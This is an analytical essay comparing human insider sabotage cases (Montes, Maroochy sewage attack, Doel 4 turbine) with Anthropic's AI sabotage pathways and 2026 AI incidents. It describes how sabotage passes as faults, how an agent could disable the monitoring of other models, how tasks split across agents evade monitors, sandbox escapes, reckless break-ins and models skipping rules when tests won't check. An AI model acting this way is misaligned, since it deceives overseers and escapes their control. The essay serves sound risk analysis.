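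Governments' use of AI has grown quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that governments are generally slow to adopt new technology, which would limit how much its models could influence officials' views. Pistillo and colleagues report that by June, Pentagon staff could create AI agents permitted to work on the department's most sensitive unclassified data. They also cite reports that the military uses systems with embedded AI to identify and prioritise targets during live operations.

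Anthropic said that credible evidence that a major government using Claude was letting any language model heavily influence high-stakes decisions would cast doubt on its assessment. The uses that Pistillo and colleagues describe do not establish this, because a model can have access to data without influencing a decision. But they make it harder to rely on governments' caution as a safeguard.

### The verdict

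| Entry | Montes, Defense Intelligence Agency |
|---|---|
| Role and access | Senior Cuba analyst who wrote assessments and briefed officials |
| Damage | Secrets passed to Cuba; distorted assessments alleged but not proved |
| One act or many | Many, over 16 years |
| Alone or with others | With Cuban intelligence officers |
| Aim | To help Nicaragua at first, then Cuba |
| Time to discovery | About 16 years from joining the DIA to her arrest |
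| Discovery | Decrypted Cuban messages |
| Nearest AI category | Decision sabotage in major governments |
| Coverage verdict | Named, if she distorted assessments |

Montes's critics accuse her of distorting the information that reached important officials, which the pathway on government decisions covers well. If she only passed on secrets, the case falls outside the test, though the leak pathway that Anthropic dropped would have covered it.

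Montes was also helping a foreign government, and Anthropic considers a similar possibility for AI. It says it cannot fully rule out an adversary planting hidden behaviour in a model that a government uses, partly because it knows little about how governments use its models. It has not seen anyone do this successfully and thinks an attempt would be unlikely to work.

### Does it take many acts?

The allegations against Montes mostly fit Anthropic's high frequency rating for this pathway, since they concern years of reports and conversations.

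But at times a single piece of her advice could have mattered a great deal. After the 1996 shootdown, she spent about two weeks as a Cuba expert with the Pentagon task force handling the crisis. There is no evidence that she misled the task force. Still, officials in a crisis have less time to compare sources and may be making decisions they cannot easily reverse.

Suppose officials plan to evacuate a base if the chance of an attack is above 20%. An adviser who believes the chance is 25% can prevent the evacuation by reporting 15%. If the attack then happens, the forecast may look like an ordinary mistake, because events with a 15% chance do sometimes occur.

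This matters for Claim 7 because the assumption about frequency supports Anthropic's main defence. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude did not have consistent goals that would lead it to sabotage government decisions. It considered this largely enough to rule out the risk, because the pathway required frequent actions in many contexts. But when it discussed sabotage of safety research, it accepted that Claude might occasionally misbehave in an unusual context, and an international crisis could be such a context.

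A model that misbehaved only rarely would probably not do so in the conversation that mattered most. Officials also tend to consult several people before a serious decision, as Cohen's office did before he sent the 1998 report to the Senate. A single piece of bad advice therefore seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but this could happen without the persistent hidden goals that Anthropic's argument is meant to rule out.

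### Decisions outside major governments

The pathway's limit to major governments is harder to justify, since Anthropic's general definition of AI sabotage includes manipulating any organisation's decisions.

The most obvious omission is the AI developer itself. Suppose an AI model summarises the safety tests of its successor for the executives who will decide whether to release it. The model could report every result accurately but describe the worrying ones as minor. The pathway on targeted sabotage comes close but does not clearly include a slanted summary of accurate results.

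Smaller governments can make decisions with global consequences too, such as how quickly to report the first cases of a new disease. Influence can also reach a major government through an outside organisation. The colleague who reported Montes in 1996 was worried about a think tank's statement to the press as well as what she told officials. An AI model that advised such a think tank might never deal with the government directly.

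These omissions do not affect the verdict on Montes, who worked inside a major government. They could matter for Claim 7 if Anthropic's safeguards focus on the decisions on its list. A useful precaution for important decisions in any organisation would be for a second person to work from the original evidence and write down a conclusion before seeing the AI model's advice.

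## Maroochy and Doel: sabotage of physical plant

The saboteurs at Maroochy and Doel each damaged a physical process, which none of the human insiders discussed so far had tried to do outside a laboratory. At Doel 4, a Belgian nuclear reactor, the damage in 2014 was obvious and clearly deliberate, but investigators never found out who was responsible. In the Ana Montes case, by contrast, investigators knew whom she worked for but never showed publicly that she had slanted a decision. In Maroochy Shire, Australia, in 2000, engineers spent weeks repairing a sewage system before they realised that someone was interfering with it.

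### Maroochy: a new system with too many faults

Maroochy Shire's sewage network had 142 pumping stations, each with a small computer that exchanged messages with a control centre by radio. The contractor Hunter Watertech installed the computers. Its site supervisor, Vitek Boden, resigned in December 1999 after about two years on the project and asked the local council for a job. The council turned him down in January 2000.

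Abrams and Weiss report in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* that pumps then stopped when they should have been running, alarms did not reach the central computer, and some stations lost contact with it.

The engineers had good reason to blame the equipment. The system was new, and it already produced up to three or four faults a day, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). Robert Stringfellow, the civil engineer in charge of the shire's water and sewage, later said it was easier at first to blame installation errors. The system also kept no log of commands, so an engineer who saw that a pump had stopped could not tell whether someone had sent a command to stop it.

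Hunter Watertech reinstalled the software and checked the whole system, but the faults continued. Settings at the pumping stations kept changing in ways the system could not have caused by itself. An employee, Mr Yager, began recording the radio traffic and traced many of the bad messages to pumping station 14. When he went there, he found the station working normally, with no sign of tampering.

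Yager then gave the real station a different number, so that any further message from "station 14" had to be false. On 16 March, he exchanged messages with the impostor and blocked it for a while. The intruder switched to another station's number, and Yager's computer briefly lost access to the network.

The attacks continued even after there was proof that a person was responsible. The council sent workers to run pumps by hand, but they could not keep up, and on 26 March a station overflowed. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran through more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area and into a tidal canal. The spill was only about 2% of the roughly 35 million litres the network handled each day, but it killed marine life and turned a creek black.

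Police stopped Boden's car on the night of 23 April, shortly after someone disabled the alarms at four stations. The car contained a laptop, a two-way radio and one of Hunter Watertech's pumping-station computers. Abrams and Weiss write in their fuller account of the evidence that police already suspected Boden and had him under surveillance, although they first describe the traffic stop as a lucky one.

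The court record published by Queensland Judgments (2002) lists 27 counts of using a restricted computer without consent, one of causing serious environmental harm and two of stealing. Boden received a two-year prison sentence. The council had spent A$176,000 on the incident, and Hunter Watertech had spent more than A$500,000.

### When repairs resemble the attack

At his trial, Boden argued that a malfunction or a mistake by council staff could have produced some of the messages. He pointed to three identical sets sent on one day from three different addresses. Prosecutors blamed him for only one set, so something else must have produced the other two.

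Two engineers testified that the other messages came from people trying to undo the damage. The repairs had therefore left traces that looked like the sabotage. Yager's recordings helped to distinguish the sabotage from the repairs, because the attack times matched the times when Boden's laptop was on.

It is harder to tell whether Boden caused the early faults. Idaho National Laboratory dates the first of them to late January, while Abrams and Weiss give both 9 February and 28 February as the start of his offences. Some of the faults in those weeks may have been ordinary problems with a new system. The end is unclear too. The problems associated with the attack stopped when police arrested Boden, but the total number of faults did not return to normal until October, because the earlier ones had compounded.

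The failed experiments at Michigan and ByteDance also looked like bad luck at first, but a laboratory can compare new results with earlier ones. Maroochy's engineers had no record of their newly installed system working well, and operators expect failures in a new system.

### Doel 4: a valve opened by hand

On 5 August 2014, someone at the Doel 4 nuclear reactor opened a valve and drained the turbine's lubricating oil. VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* reports that about 65,000 litres escaped in 37 minutes. The plant shut down automatically, but too late to save the turbine.

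The Belgian broadcaster BRF reports that the saboteur had also turned round the sign on the valve, so that it still read "closed". World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014) reports that, within a week, Belgian regulators thought a worker had probably drained the oil deliberately. Faulty software can change a setting at a pumping station, but it can't open a manual valve and turn its sign round.

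The turbine was in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and the sabotage did not damage the reactor. Engineers in Germany repaired the turbine for €30 million, and the plant restarted on 19 December, as AFP's *Drone spotted over Belgium nuclear plant* (2014) reports. The outage had lasted 136 days. At the plant's full capacity of 1,039 megawatts, the lost output would have been:

1,039 megawatts × 24 hours × 136 days ≈ 3.4 million megawatt-hours

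That loss explains why damage estimates vary so much. BRF puts the combined cost of the repair and the outage at nearly €140 million, so the lost electricity production probably cost the operator several times as much as the turbine repair.

### An investigation without a culprit

Federal prosecutors took over the case. In December 2014, VRT NWS reported that investigators were focusing on terrorism, although prosecutors would neither confirm nor rule it out. Five years later, prosecutors published a composite portrait of the suspect, a white man in dark clothes and glasses. They said he "must be an employee or a subcontractor" of Engie, the plant's owner (Galindo, *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor*). Dozens of people called with tips.

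Prosecutors closed the file in 2022, and nobody had publicly identified the saboteur when BRF looked back at the case in August 2024. The investigation had failed partly because too many people could have reached the valve. Badges did not restrict workers to the areas they needed, and the area around the valve had too few cameras.

In a book published for the tenth anniversary, the energy specialist Alex Polfliet argues that Doel had a serious security problem. Polfliet says there were two attempts to sabotage pumps in the weeks before the sabotage, and that two workers had left in 2012 to join Islamic State in Syria. In the months afterwards, the plant dismissed people on security grounds, reportedly about 60. None of this shows who opened the valve. BRF points out that nobody claimed responsibility, and a resentful employee would fit the evidence too.

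The training slides *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (Bunn and Sagan, 2018) mention one of the men who went to Syria. He had passed a security review in 2009 and had access to a vital part of the plant, but he left almost two years before the sabotage. According to the slides, the saboteur did not intend to release radiation. The choice of target supports this, but the saboteur has not been identified, so their intentions remain uncertain.

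Belgium's nuclear regulator ordered more cameras and a better badge system. It also required people to enter certain areas in pairs, according to The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*. These measures might help identify a future saboteur, but they came too late to show who had been near the valve in August.

### Why managers suspect the machine first

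A few months before the sabotage at Doel, Bunn and Sagan (2014) warned in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that nuclear managers tend to underestimate the threat from their own staff. Disgruntled workers had carried out many of the known acts of nuclear sabotage. In one such case, at South Africa's Koeberg plant in 1982, an insider detonated explosives on a reactor vessel before the plant began operating.

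Other incidents were much less clear. In 2012, workers at San Onofre in California found engine coolant in the oil of a backup generator, and the company reported only "evidence of potential tampering". In an older study, the US nuclear regulator counted 32 "possibly deliberate" damaging acts between 1974 and 1980. Sabotage can be hard to distinguish from ordinary breakdowns, so a count of physical sabotage probably includes some accidents and omits some sabotage.

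Bunn and Sagan think professional habits contribute to the problem. Many people in nuclear security trained as engineers or safety specialists and learned to prevent accidents and natural disasters. Unlike those hazards, an intruder can respond to a defense by changing methods, as Yager's did almost at once.

Frequent false alarms make people even less suspicious. At Y-12, an American nuclear weapons site, a new detection system produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one. When three protesters cut through the fences in 2012 and began hammering on a building that stored weapons-grade uranium, the guards inside assumed the noise was construction work.

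AI developers could make the same error. When OpenAI's agents crashed the company's software store in July 2026, staff replaced it and resumed testing, much as Hunter Watertech had reinstalled its software. The agents had not crashed the store on purpose. AI agents make many honest mistakes, so an operator who found a harmful command in an agent's work would usually be right to call it a mistake. A misaligned agent's sabotage could therefore pass as a mistake even if the agent hid nothing.

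### Can an AI model reach a pump or a valve?

In RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (January 2025), Martin and Mercer argued that most AI systems had little ability to act on physical objects, "at least for now", and would have to work through something else, such as an infrastructure control system. They expected robots to reduce this limitation.

This argument works well for Doel. An AI model without a body could not have opened that valve or turned the sign. It could have asked a technician to open the valve, though, and the technician might have agreed if the request looked like routine maintenance. Barrett and colleagues warned about this kind of unwitting help.

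It offers much less reassurance about Maroochy, because Boden caused the spill without touching a pump. He drove around the area only to keep his radio within range of the network. An AI agent that already had permission to send commands to the pumping stations would not need the car or the stolen equipment. It would still need to know the system, and witnesses at Boden's trial thought the intruder knew it better than the council's own technical staff probably did. A plant that used an AI agent to run its controls would presumably give it that knowledge.

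The best-documented AI incidents of 2026, the attacks on Hugging Face and on the open-source maintainer, involved computers and code rather than machinery, so they do not show how far the gap has narrowed. Breaking into a server does not by itself let an attacker operate a power station, whose controls may be on a separate network and whose equipment may have mechanical safety devices that bad commands cannot override.

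The military targeting that Pistillo and colleagues describe is the clearest sign that AI output now has physical consequences. Counting robots would underestimate AI's physical reach, because people and weapons also act on a model's advice. The risk of another attack like Maroochy depends largely on how many plants and electricity grids let AI agents issue commands without a person's approval, and that number remains unclear.

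### The verdicts

| Entry | Boden, Maroochy Shire | Unknown insider, Doel 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Role and access | Former site supervisor for the contractor, using stolen equipment | Employee or subcontractor with access to the turbine area |
| Damage | 800,000 litres of sewage spilled; months of faults | Wrecked turbine; 136-day outage |
| One act or many | Many, over about two to three months | One known act |
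| Alone or with others | Alone | Unknown |
| Aim | Apparently revenge on the council and his former employer | Unknown |
| Time to discovery | About five to seven weeks from the first faults to proof of interference | Damage at once; sabotage suspected within a week; culprit never identified |
| Discovery | Recorded radio messages | An open valve |
| Nearest AI category | Targeted sabotage of safety research | None |
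| Coverage verdict | Absent | Absent |

Maroochy is harder to classify than Doel. Boden tampered with computer settings, and targeted sabotage includes tampering with an experiment. But sabotaged research does harm by leaving people with wrong results or none, whereas Boden's tampering did harm by stopping pumps, which let sewage escape. An overflowing sewer also has no obvious counterpart in a research company, unlike deleted databases and locked accounts.

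Both verdicts are "absent" because Anthropic's list omits physical plant without excluding it. All eight pathways concern AI developers or major governments, which might suggest a deliberate omission, but concentrating on some organisations does not exclude the rest. The closest Anthropic comes to stating the list's scope is its February description of the eight as "sufficiently representative", which presents them as a sample of the possible routes to catastrophe. Anthropic does not exclude physical plant there as its April threat model excludes intentional misuse.

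Neither case came close to a global catastrophe, and a model that ruined one turbine would not refute Claim 7. A model in control of a national electricity grid would be more serious, but a government would first have to give it that control, and the grid's operators would have their own protections.

An agent could act more directly if it managed power and cooling for the AI developer's own data centre. It could shut down the computers that monitor other models, and the shutdown could look like an equipment fault. A reviewer reading the agent's commands would need to understand the cooling system to see that anything was wrong. Engineers might spend days on repairs, as they did at Maroochy, while the other models kept working unmonitored.

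Removing the culprit could be easier than at Doel if every suspect were a copy of the same model, because the developer could withdraw all of them without knowing which copy had acted. But if employees, contractors and different models shared one account, the developer would have too many suspects, as at Doel. Requiring a second approval for dangerous commands, from a person or an unrelated model, would help.

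The developer could also make the monitored models stop automatically whenever their monitoring fails. It would then not need to diagnose the fault in time, because the models would stop whether the cause was sabotage or a broken fan.

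## What the lists name, stretch to cover and omit

Anthropic's eight pathways name what the saboteur did in four of the twelve human cases, partly name it in five and omit it in three. The last column of the table uses the same coding rule for the four abilities that Anthropic researchers tested in 2024: human decision sabotage, code sabotage, sandbagging and undermining oversight.

| Case | Eight pathways (2026) | Four abilities (2024) |
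|---|---|---|
| Lloyd, Omega | Partly named: targeted sabotage | Partly named: code sabotage |
| Lu, Eaton | Partly named: targeted sabotage | Partly named: code sabotage |
| Akhter brothers, Opexus | Named: targeted sabotage | Absent |
| Childs, San Francisco | Absent | Absent |
| Bhrigu, Michigan | Named: targeted sabotage | Partly named: code sabotage |
| Tian, ByteDance | Named: sabotage at other AI developers | Named: code sabotage |
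| Dookhan, Hinton laboratory | Partly named: diffuse sandbagging | Partly named: undermining oversight |
| Tipton, Hot Lotto | Partly named: code backdoors | Partly named: code sabotage |
| Jia Tan, XZ Utils | Partly named: code backdoors | Named: code sabotage and decision sabotage |
| Montes, Defense Intelligence Agency | Named, if she distorted assessments: government decisions | Named, on the same condition: decision sabotage |
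| Boden, Maroochy | Absent | Absent |
| Unknown insider, Doel 4 | Absent | Absent |

The older list does almost as well with half as many categories. It misses the Akhter brothers because none of the four abilities involves deleting anything. But it handles XZ Utils better, since decision sabotage covers the pressure on Lasse Collin and code sabotage covers the backdoor. (Combining categories like this would not improve any verdict on the eight pathways.)

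OpenAI's entries are too brief to code, and Google DeepMind has no list. Restoring the leak pathway from Anthropic (2025) would change nothing, because theft alone is not sabotage. Anthropic's six-pathway list of April 2026 would do slightly worse. It only partly names the ByteDance case, and Anthropic deliberately left out government decisions.

### Verdicts that could go the other way

The Akhter brothers' deletions and Bhrigu's repeated tampering count as "named" only because close calls were scored in the list's favour. A stricter reader would call both cases partly named and drop Montes, since nobody has shown publicly that she distorted an assessment. ByteDance would then be the only named case.

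A more generous reader could count the code that Lloyd and Lu planted as very damaging bugs, ignoring the missing backups and the trigger, and might accept Boden's changes to pump settings as a kind of tampering that the list partly names. The list would then name six cases, partly name four and omit two. It omits Childs and the Doel saboteur on either reading, so those two cases are the strongest evidence of gaps. The twelve cases are not a random sample, so the totals do not show how common each kind of sabotage is.

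### Missing outcomes and missing tactics

Anthropic sorts its pathways mainly by outcome, such as a backdoor in its code or a copy of the model running elsewhere, and METR (2026) describes them the same way. Anthropic has not assessed how likely an outcome is, or what would prevent it, if that outcome is missing from the list. Where the list omits only a tactic, Anthropic has assessed the outcome but may have overestimated how hard it is to reach.

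| Gap | Main cases | What is missing | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to removal | Childs, Lu | Outcome | New pathway |
| Physical plant | Boden, Doel 4 | Outcome | A sentence on data centres; an open exclusion for other plant |
| Sabotage of peers | Tian, Bhrigu | Some of the targets | A sentence under targeted sabotage |
| Slow corruption of ordinary records | Dookhan | Some targets and a motive | A sentence under diffuse sandbagging, and a new look at safeguards |
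| Winning or abusing a maintenance post | Jia Tan, Tipton | Tactic | A sentence under code backdoors |
| Collusion | Tipton, OpenAI's agents | Tactic | A second rating for each pathway |

Resistance to removal is the best candidate for a new pathway. It would cover cases where a developer knows a model is misbehaving but would suffer too much damage by withdrawing it. Childs, Lu and the models in the blackmail experiment all found ways to make their removal damaging. The omission also weakens the list's treatment of the other pathways, because withdrawing the model is one of Anthropic's main remedies for all of them.

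A full pathway for physical plant seems premature. Anthropic could mention the power and cooling of its own data centres under targeted sabotage. It could openly exclude pumps, turbines and electricity grids, and state what evidence would make it reconsider, as it already does for governments' use of AI.

To cover sabotage of peers, Anthropic could extend its targeted sabotage category to ordinary training runs and to agents that monitor or test other models. This would include the dangerous attacks without classifying every conflict between coding agents as a catastrophic risk.

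To cover the ordinary records, Anthropic could easily extend diffuse sandbagging to include work falsified to look better than it is, but its strongest protection against that pathway is Claude's apparent lack of harmful goals, which would not stop a model that merely cuts corners. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic describes training episodes in which a model recognised a rule and then made excuses for not following it. An automated classifier flagged about 2% of Claude Mythos 5's late training episodes for this. The most common excuse, in 42% of all flagged episodes, was that the tests would not check. The overall rate did not rise during training, so training was not obviously teaching the habit.

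The backdoor pathway could cover Jia Tan and Tipton if Anthropic dropped the requirement that a backdoor help future AI models and added the abuse of a trusted post. AI models already hold such posts. The August report describes code reviews by Claude Opus 4.8, and Mowshowitz infers from it that people no longer do most of Anthropic's internal code reviews. If so, the "high complexity" rating for backdoors may be too reassuring.

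Anthropic could cover collusion without a separate category by rating each pathway twice, once for a single model and once for many cooperating copies. In February, it argued that copies of Claude would struggle to share a complex plan because they communicate in plain text that people or automated monitors check. It also expected that someone would probably notice in time if a plan spread to hundreds of copies over a few days.

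The agents that Wijk and colleagues studied spread their plans in plain text to hundreds of copies. As Anderson points out, OpenAI had deliberately turned off monitoring for those tests, so the result does not refute Anthropic's argument, which assumes safeguards like its own. Anderson also describes a 2025 spying campaign in which a hacking group divided its work into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents. A monitor that judges one agent at a time could miss a plan that AI models divided in the same way.

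Omega Engineering falls outside these six groups. A sentence about destroying backups would cover it.

### Pathways without a human precedent

Five of the eight pathways have at least a partial match among the human cases. Self-exfiltration, persistent rogue internal deployment and poisoning a successor's training data have no close match. Muneeb Akhter's hour inside Opexus was too short to count as a persistent rogue deployment. Dookhan drafted procedures for her laboratory after she left the testing area, but there is no sign that she used them to mislead other chemists.

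These pathways depend on abilities people do not have. An employee cannot copy himself to another company's computers or write the data his employer will use to build his replacement. The lack of human cases is therefore not evidence that AI models are unlikely to do these things. Anthropic's criteria allow for attacks that AI makes newly possible, and there is good reason to expect some because software can be copied.

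Tests of AI models are more informative here. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the three break-ins. Anthropic later simulated ordinary technical work that a model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, a closed test environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%, but the newer Mythos 5.1 never did. However, leaving a sandbox to finish a task is very different from running undetected for weeks.

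Because escape has no human precedent, estimates of the damage it would do rely on argument. Anthropic wrote in February that the benefit of catching Claude trying to escape arguably outweighed the harm of a successful escape. Mowshowitz disagrees, at least about the more capable model Anthropic now uses internally, and sees no reason to assume its escape would do little harm.

The reverse test suggests that the list started from what is new about AI. Three of its pathways describe things only software can do, but no pathway describes becoming indispensable, which people have always been able to do. Recorded cases of insider sabotage are therefore more useful for finding missing pathways than for deciding which ones to remove.

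### Would a few detections be enough?

Anthropic's case also depends on how it responds after someone notices sabotage. In February, it wrote that "just a handful of unambiguous detected sabotage attempts" could lead it to withdraw a model from important work, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely. In August, it argued that a saboteur would probably need several attempts, that some would happen where Anthropic was looking, that its monitors would catch at least one, and that Anthropic would respond.

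In several cases, someone had a warning well before the organisation dealt with the problem.

| Case | Early warning | First response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childs | His manager learned that only he could log in | None | 14 months until the city tried to reassign him |
| Dookhan | She reported 617 tests in one month | A review of one month's paperwork | About 18 months until managers moved her |
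| Montes | A colleague reported his suspicions | An interview seven months later | More than five years until her arrest |
| Bhrigu | Ames smelled alcohol in her bottle | Police investigated Ames | About seven weeks until the cameras |
| Boden | Radio messages proved interference | Workers ran pumps by hand | More than five weeks until his arrest |
| OpenAI's agents | Staff found agents using a message board | Tests continued | 23 days until OpenAI linked them to the attack |

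The responses failed for different reasons. Montes and Dookhan gave plausible explanations that the people checking them accepted too easily. Childs's manager understood the problem but needed him to finish the network. At Maroochy, the engineers had proof of interference but could not find the intruder.

Clear evidence that was cheap to act on brought a much faster response. The UK AI Security Institute stopped its tests within an hour of noticing unusual traffic from Mythos 5 and other agents. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet. Its assumption therefore seems reasonable for unambiguous evidence, but most of the human saboteurs left evidence with an innocent explanation. (The record cannot show how often early warnings work, because sabotage that someone stops at once rarely becomes a well-known case.)

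A simple calculation shows why interpretation matters. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, and each has an independent 25% chance of reaching a human reviewer. The chance that a reviewer sees at least one is:

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

If reviewers recognise only 20% of the attempts they see, and judge each one independently, the chance of a remedy falls to:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

But people in one organisation often share an explanation, as the engineers at Maroochy did when they blamed a new installation. If there is a 20% chance that everyone reads the evidence correctly and an 80% chance that everyone misreads it, the chance of a remedy is:

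0.94 × 0.2 ≈ 19%

The numbers are invented, but they show that extra detections help less when people interpret them all the same way. Mowshowitz makes the related objection that a dangerous attempt might resemble the milder misbehaviour that developers already see and tolerate.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's monitoring also passes what it flags through a second filter, which reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases removed most of the real problems. Researchers then read about 50 records of AI activity a week. In February, Anthropic admitted that it had put only modest effort into checking whether employees' reports of bad behaviour were reliable, and that it was not confident it would hear about every important problem.

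Anthropic has since described a warning that it discounted. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks designed to teach it to respect boundaries and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it, and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

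Outside reviewers can miss such warnings if they rely on the developer's account. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, describes the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. For its separate investigation of the break-ins, METR has much wider access, including to transcripts and employees.

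### Agents that leave the problem to others

At the Hinton laboratory, several chemists noticed parts of what Dookhan was doing, but their managers never put the observations together. Teams of AI agents can also leave a problem unaddressed because no member takes responsibility for it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine agents, a project manager and eight programmers, running on the same model.

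In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even perfect software would have had to treat 27 patients, at an average cost of:

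(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to give up some safety or some savings. Teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, agents built a news recommender, and safety meant avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, so a good result on one task was a poor guide to the result on the other.

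Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Teams tested the finished software less often, so they found fewer of its dangerous errors. When they did find one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams, on average. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

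Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best results came from giving one agent responsibility for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, and having the project manager write a safety specification. The experiment used only Claude models, and none of the agents was trying to sabotage anything. Still, a developer that asks a team of agents to look for sabotage should not assume that adding agents will make the team more likely to act.

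### Four real break-ins

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a piece of data hidden in a fictional network. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

| Model | What it did | Nearest pathway | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
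| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying to abandon the task | None | Absent |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | None | Absent |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed | Code backdoors for future models | Partly named |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped | None | Absent |

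None of these incidents fits a pathway well. The victims were not targeted for being AI developers or governments, and the models were not sabotaging safety research. OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a test. Mythos 5's hidden code resembles a backdoor, but the model was trying to solve its task, with no apparent aim of helping future models.

The verdicts also depend on how Anthropic diagnosed the incidents. In July, it thought they were closer to an operational failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. Its August threat model excludes honest mistakes, although in February Anthropic had included them when the stakes were high. Under the July diagnosis, then, Anthropic left the three unmatched break-ins out on purpose. By September, it had concluded that the models were misaligned, and it blamed recklessness and biased reasoning,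 in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Under that diagnosis, the break-ins were within the threat model's scope but missing from its list.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. Its August report relies heavily on models being bad at hiding what they do, but the company's offline monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's actions even though the model hid nothing. The monitor flagged only about 1% of those actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the target as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

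The two victim organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins either. Anthropic found the first three incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure led it to search its records. It did not find the fourth, which dated from January, until August.

Newer models behave better but still sometimes cause harm. In 150 simulated runs of a similar test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The simulation was designed to provoke such behaviour, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they recognise tests.

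The four break-ins do not refute Claim 7, Anthropic's claim of sufficiency, because they did limited damage. But they are among the best-documented cases of real harm by AI models, and the list describes them poorly. Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its main threat models. A separate threat model for cyberattacks would suit these incidents better than a ninth pathway, because reckless attacks on outsiders can happen without any plan to undermine an AI developer or a government.

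## How far human cases can tell us about AI

The twelve human cases are only partly informative about a threat list written for AI. They are good evidence that a harmful method exists, but poor evidence of how often an AI model would use it, because the motives can differ. Most of the human saboteurs had a grudge against their victims, a wish to hide, or both. The Claude models that broke into real companies had no grudge against their victims and apparently no wish to hide.

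### Saboteurs nobody caught

The record contains only sabotage that somebody recognised, so the most successful saboteurs are missing from it. Martin and Mercer write that the best insiders may never be found, and that organisations tend to treat a lack of evidence as proof that nothing happened.

The cases missing from the record probably differ from the known ones. Suppose saboteurs commit 100 acts, of which 50 destroy something and 50 quietly spoil something. If organisations recognise 80% of the destructive acts and 10% of the quiet ones, the record will contain 40 destructive acts and 5 quiet ones. Quiet sabotage will then make up 11% of the record, although it was half of all the acts.

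Tactics with an innocent explanation, such as careless work, a slanted summary or a slightly wrong dataset, are the most likely to stay hidden. Eddie Tipton and Ana Montes also nearly escaped detection, since neither his lottery draws nor her assessments gave investigators their first clue.

Despite this bias, a single recorded case can refute the claim that a threat list covers every important method, however unusual the way the case came to light. But recorded cases cannot prove that a list is complete. Even if Anthropic's list had included the methods used in all twelve cases, undetected saboteurs might have used others.

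Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, applies the same logic to experiments on human judgement. The experiments cover too few tasks and kinds of expert to show how good experts are in general, but they refute the general claim that people's intuitive inferences can be trusted.

The record's bias against hidden sabotage may even make Anthropic's list look worse than it is. Much of that sabotage is presumably careless work and slanted advice, which the list's pathways on diffuse sandbagging and government decisions describe quite well. A fuller record might therefore contain a larger share of cases that the list covers, but it would still include some that the list misses, such as the Terry Childs case.

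### Are the two risks the same?

Pistillo and colleagues base their claim that AI and human insider risks are "functionally indistinguishable" largely on a definition. In the official US frameworks they cite, an insider has authorised access and does something harmful with it, knowingly or not. AI models now have such access, and tests have shown they can take harmful actions. Motive plays no part in this definition, so a spy and a model that leaks a file by mistake both qualify.

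The same memorandum suggests that AI models may pose a higher risk than people, because governments already run programmes to detect human insiders and have few for AI. That is plausible, but it means the two risks differ in at least one important way, since the harm an insider does depends on the safeguards in place as well as on access.

Barrett and colleagues are much more sceptical of the comparison. In an early version of their draft safety case, they assumed that oversight which works on people would work equally well on AI. They withdrew this assumption because they had no evidence for it and because AI systems differ from people in speed and output. They also point out that an AI system might use a strategy no person would think of or could carry out, so a comparison with people could understate the danger.

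Their criticism is convincing against the argument that a model is safe because a person of similar ability could not get away with sabotage. Testing a threat list against human cases requires only the much weaker assumption that an AI model with the right access could do what the person did.

Some human tactics pass that test more easily than others:

| Human tactic | For an AI model | Main reason |
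|---|---|---|
| Deleting databases before anyone reacts (Akhter brothers) | Easier | Speed |
| Falsifying results in bulk (Dookhan) | Easier | Copies can share the work |
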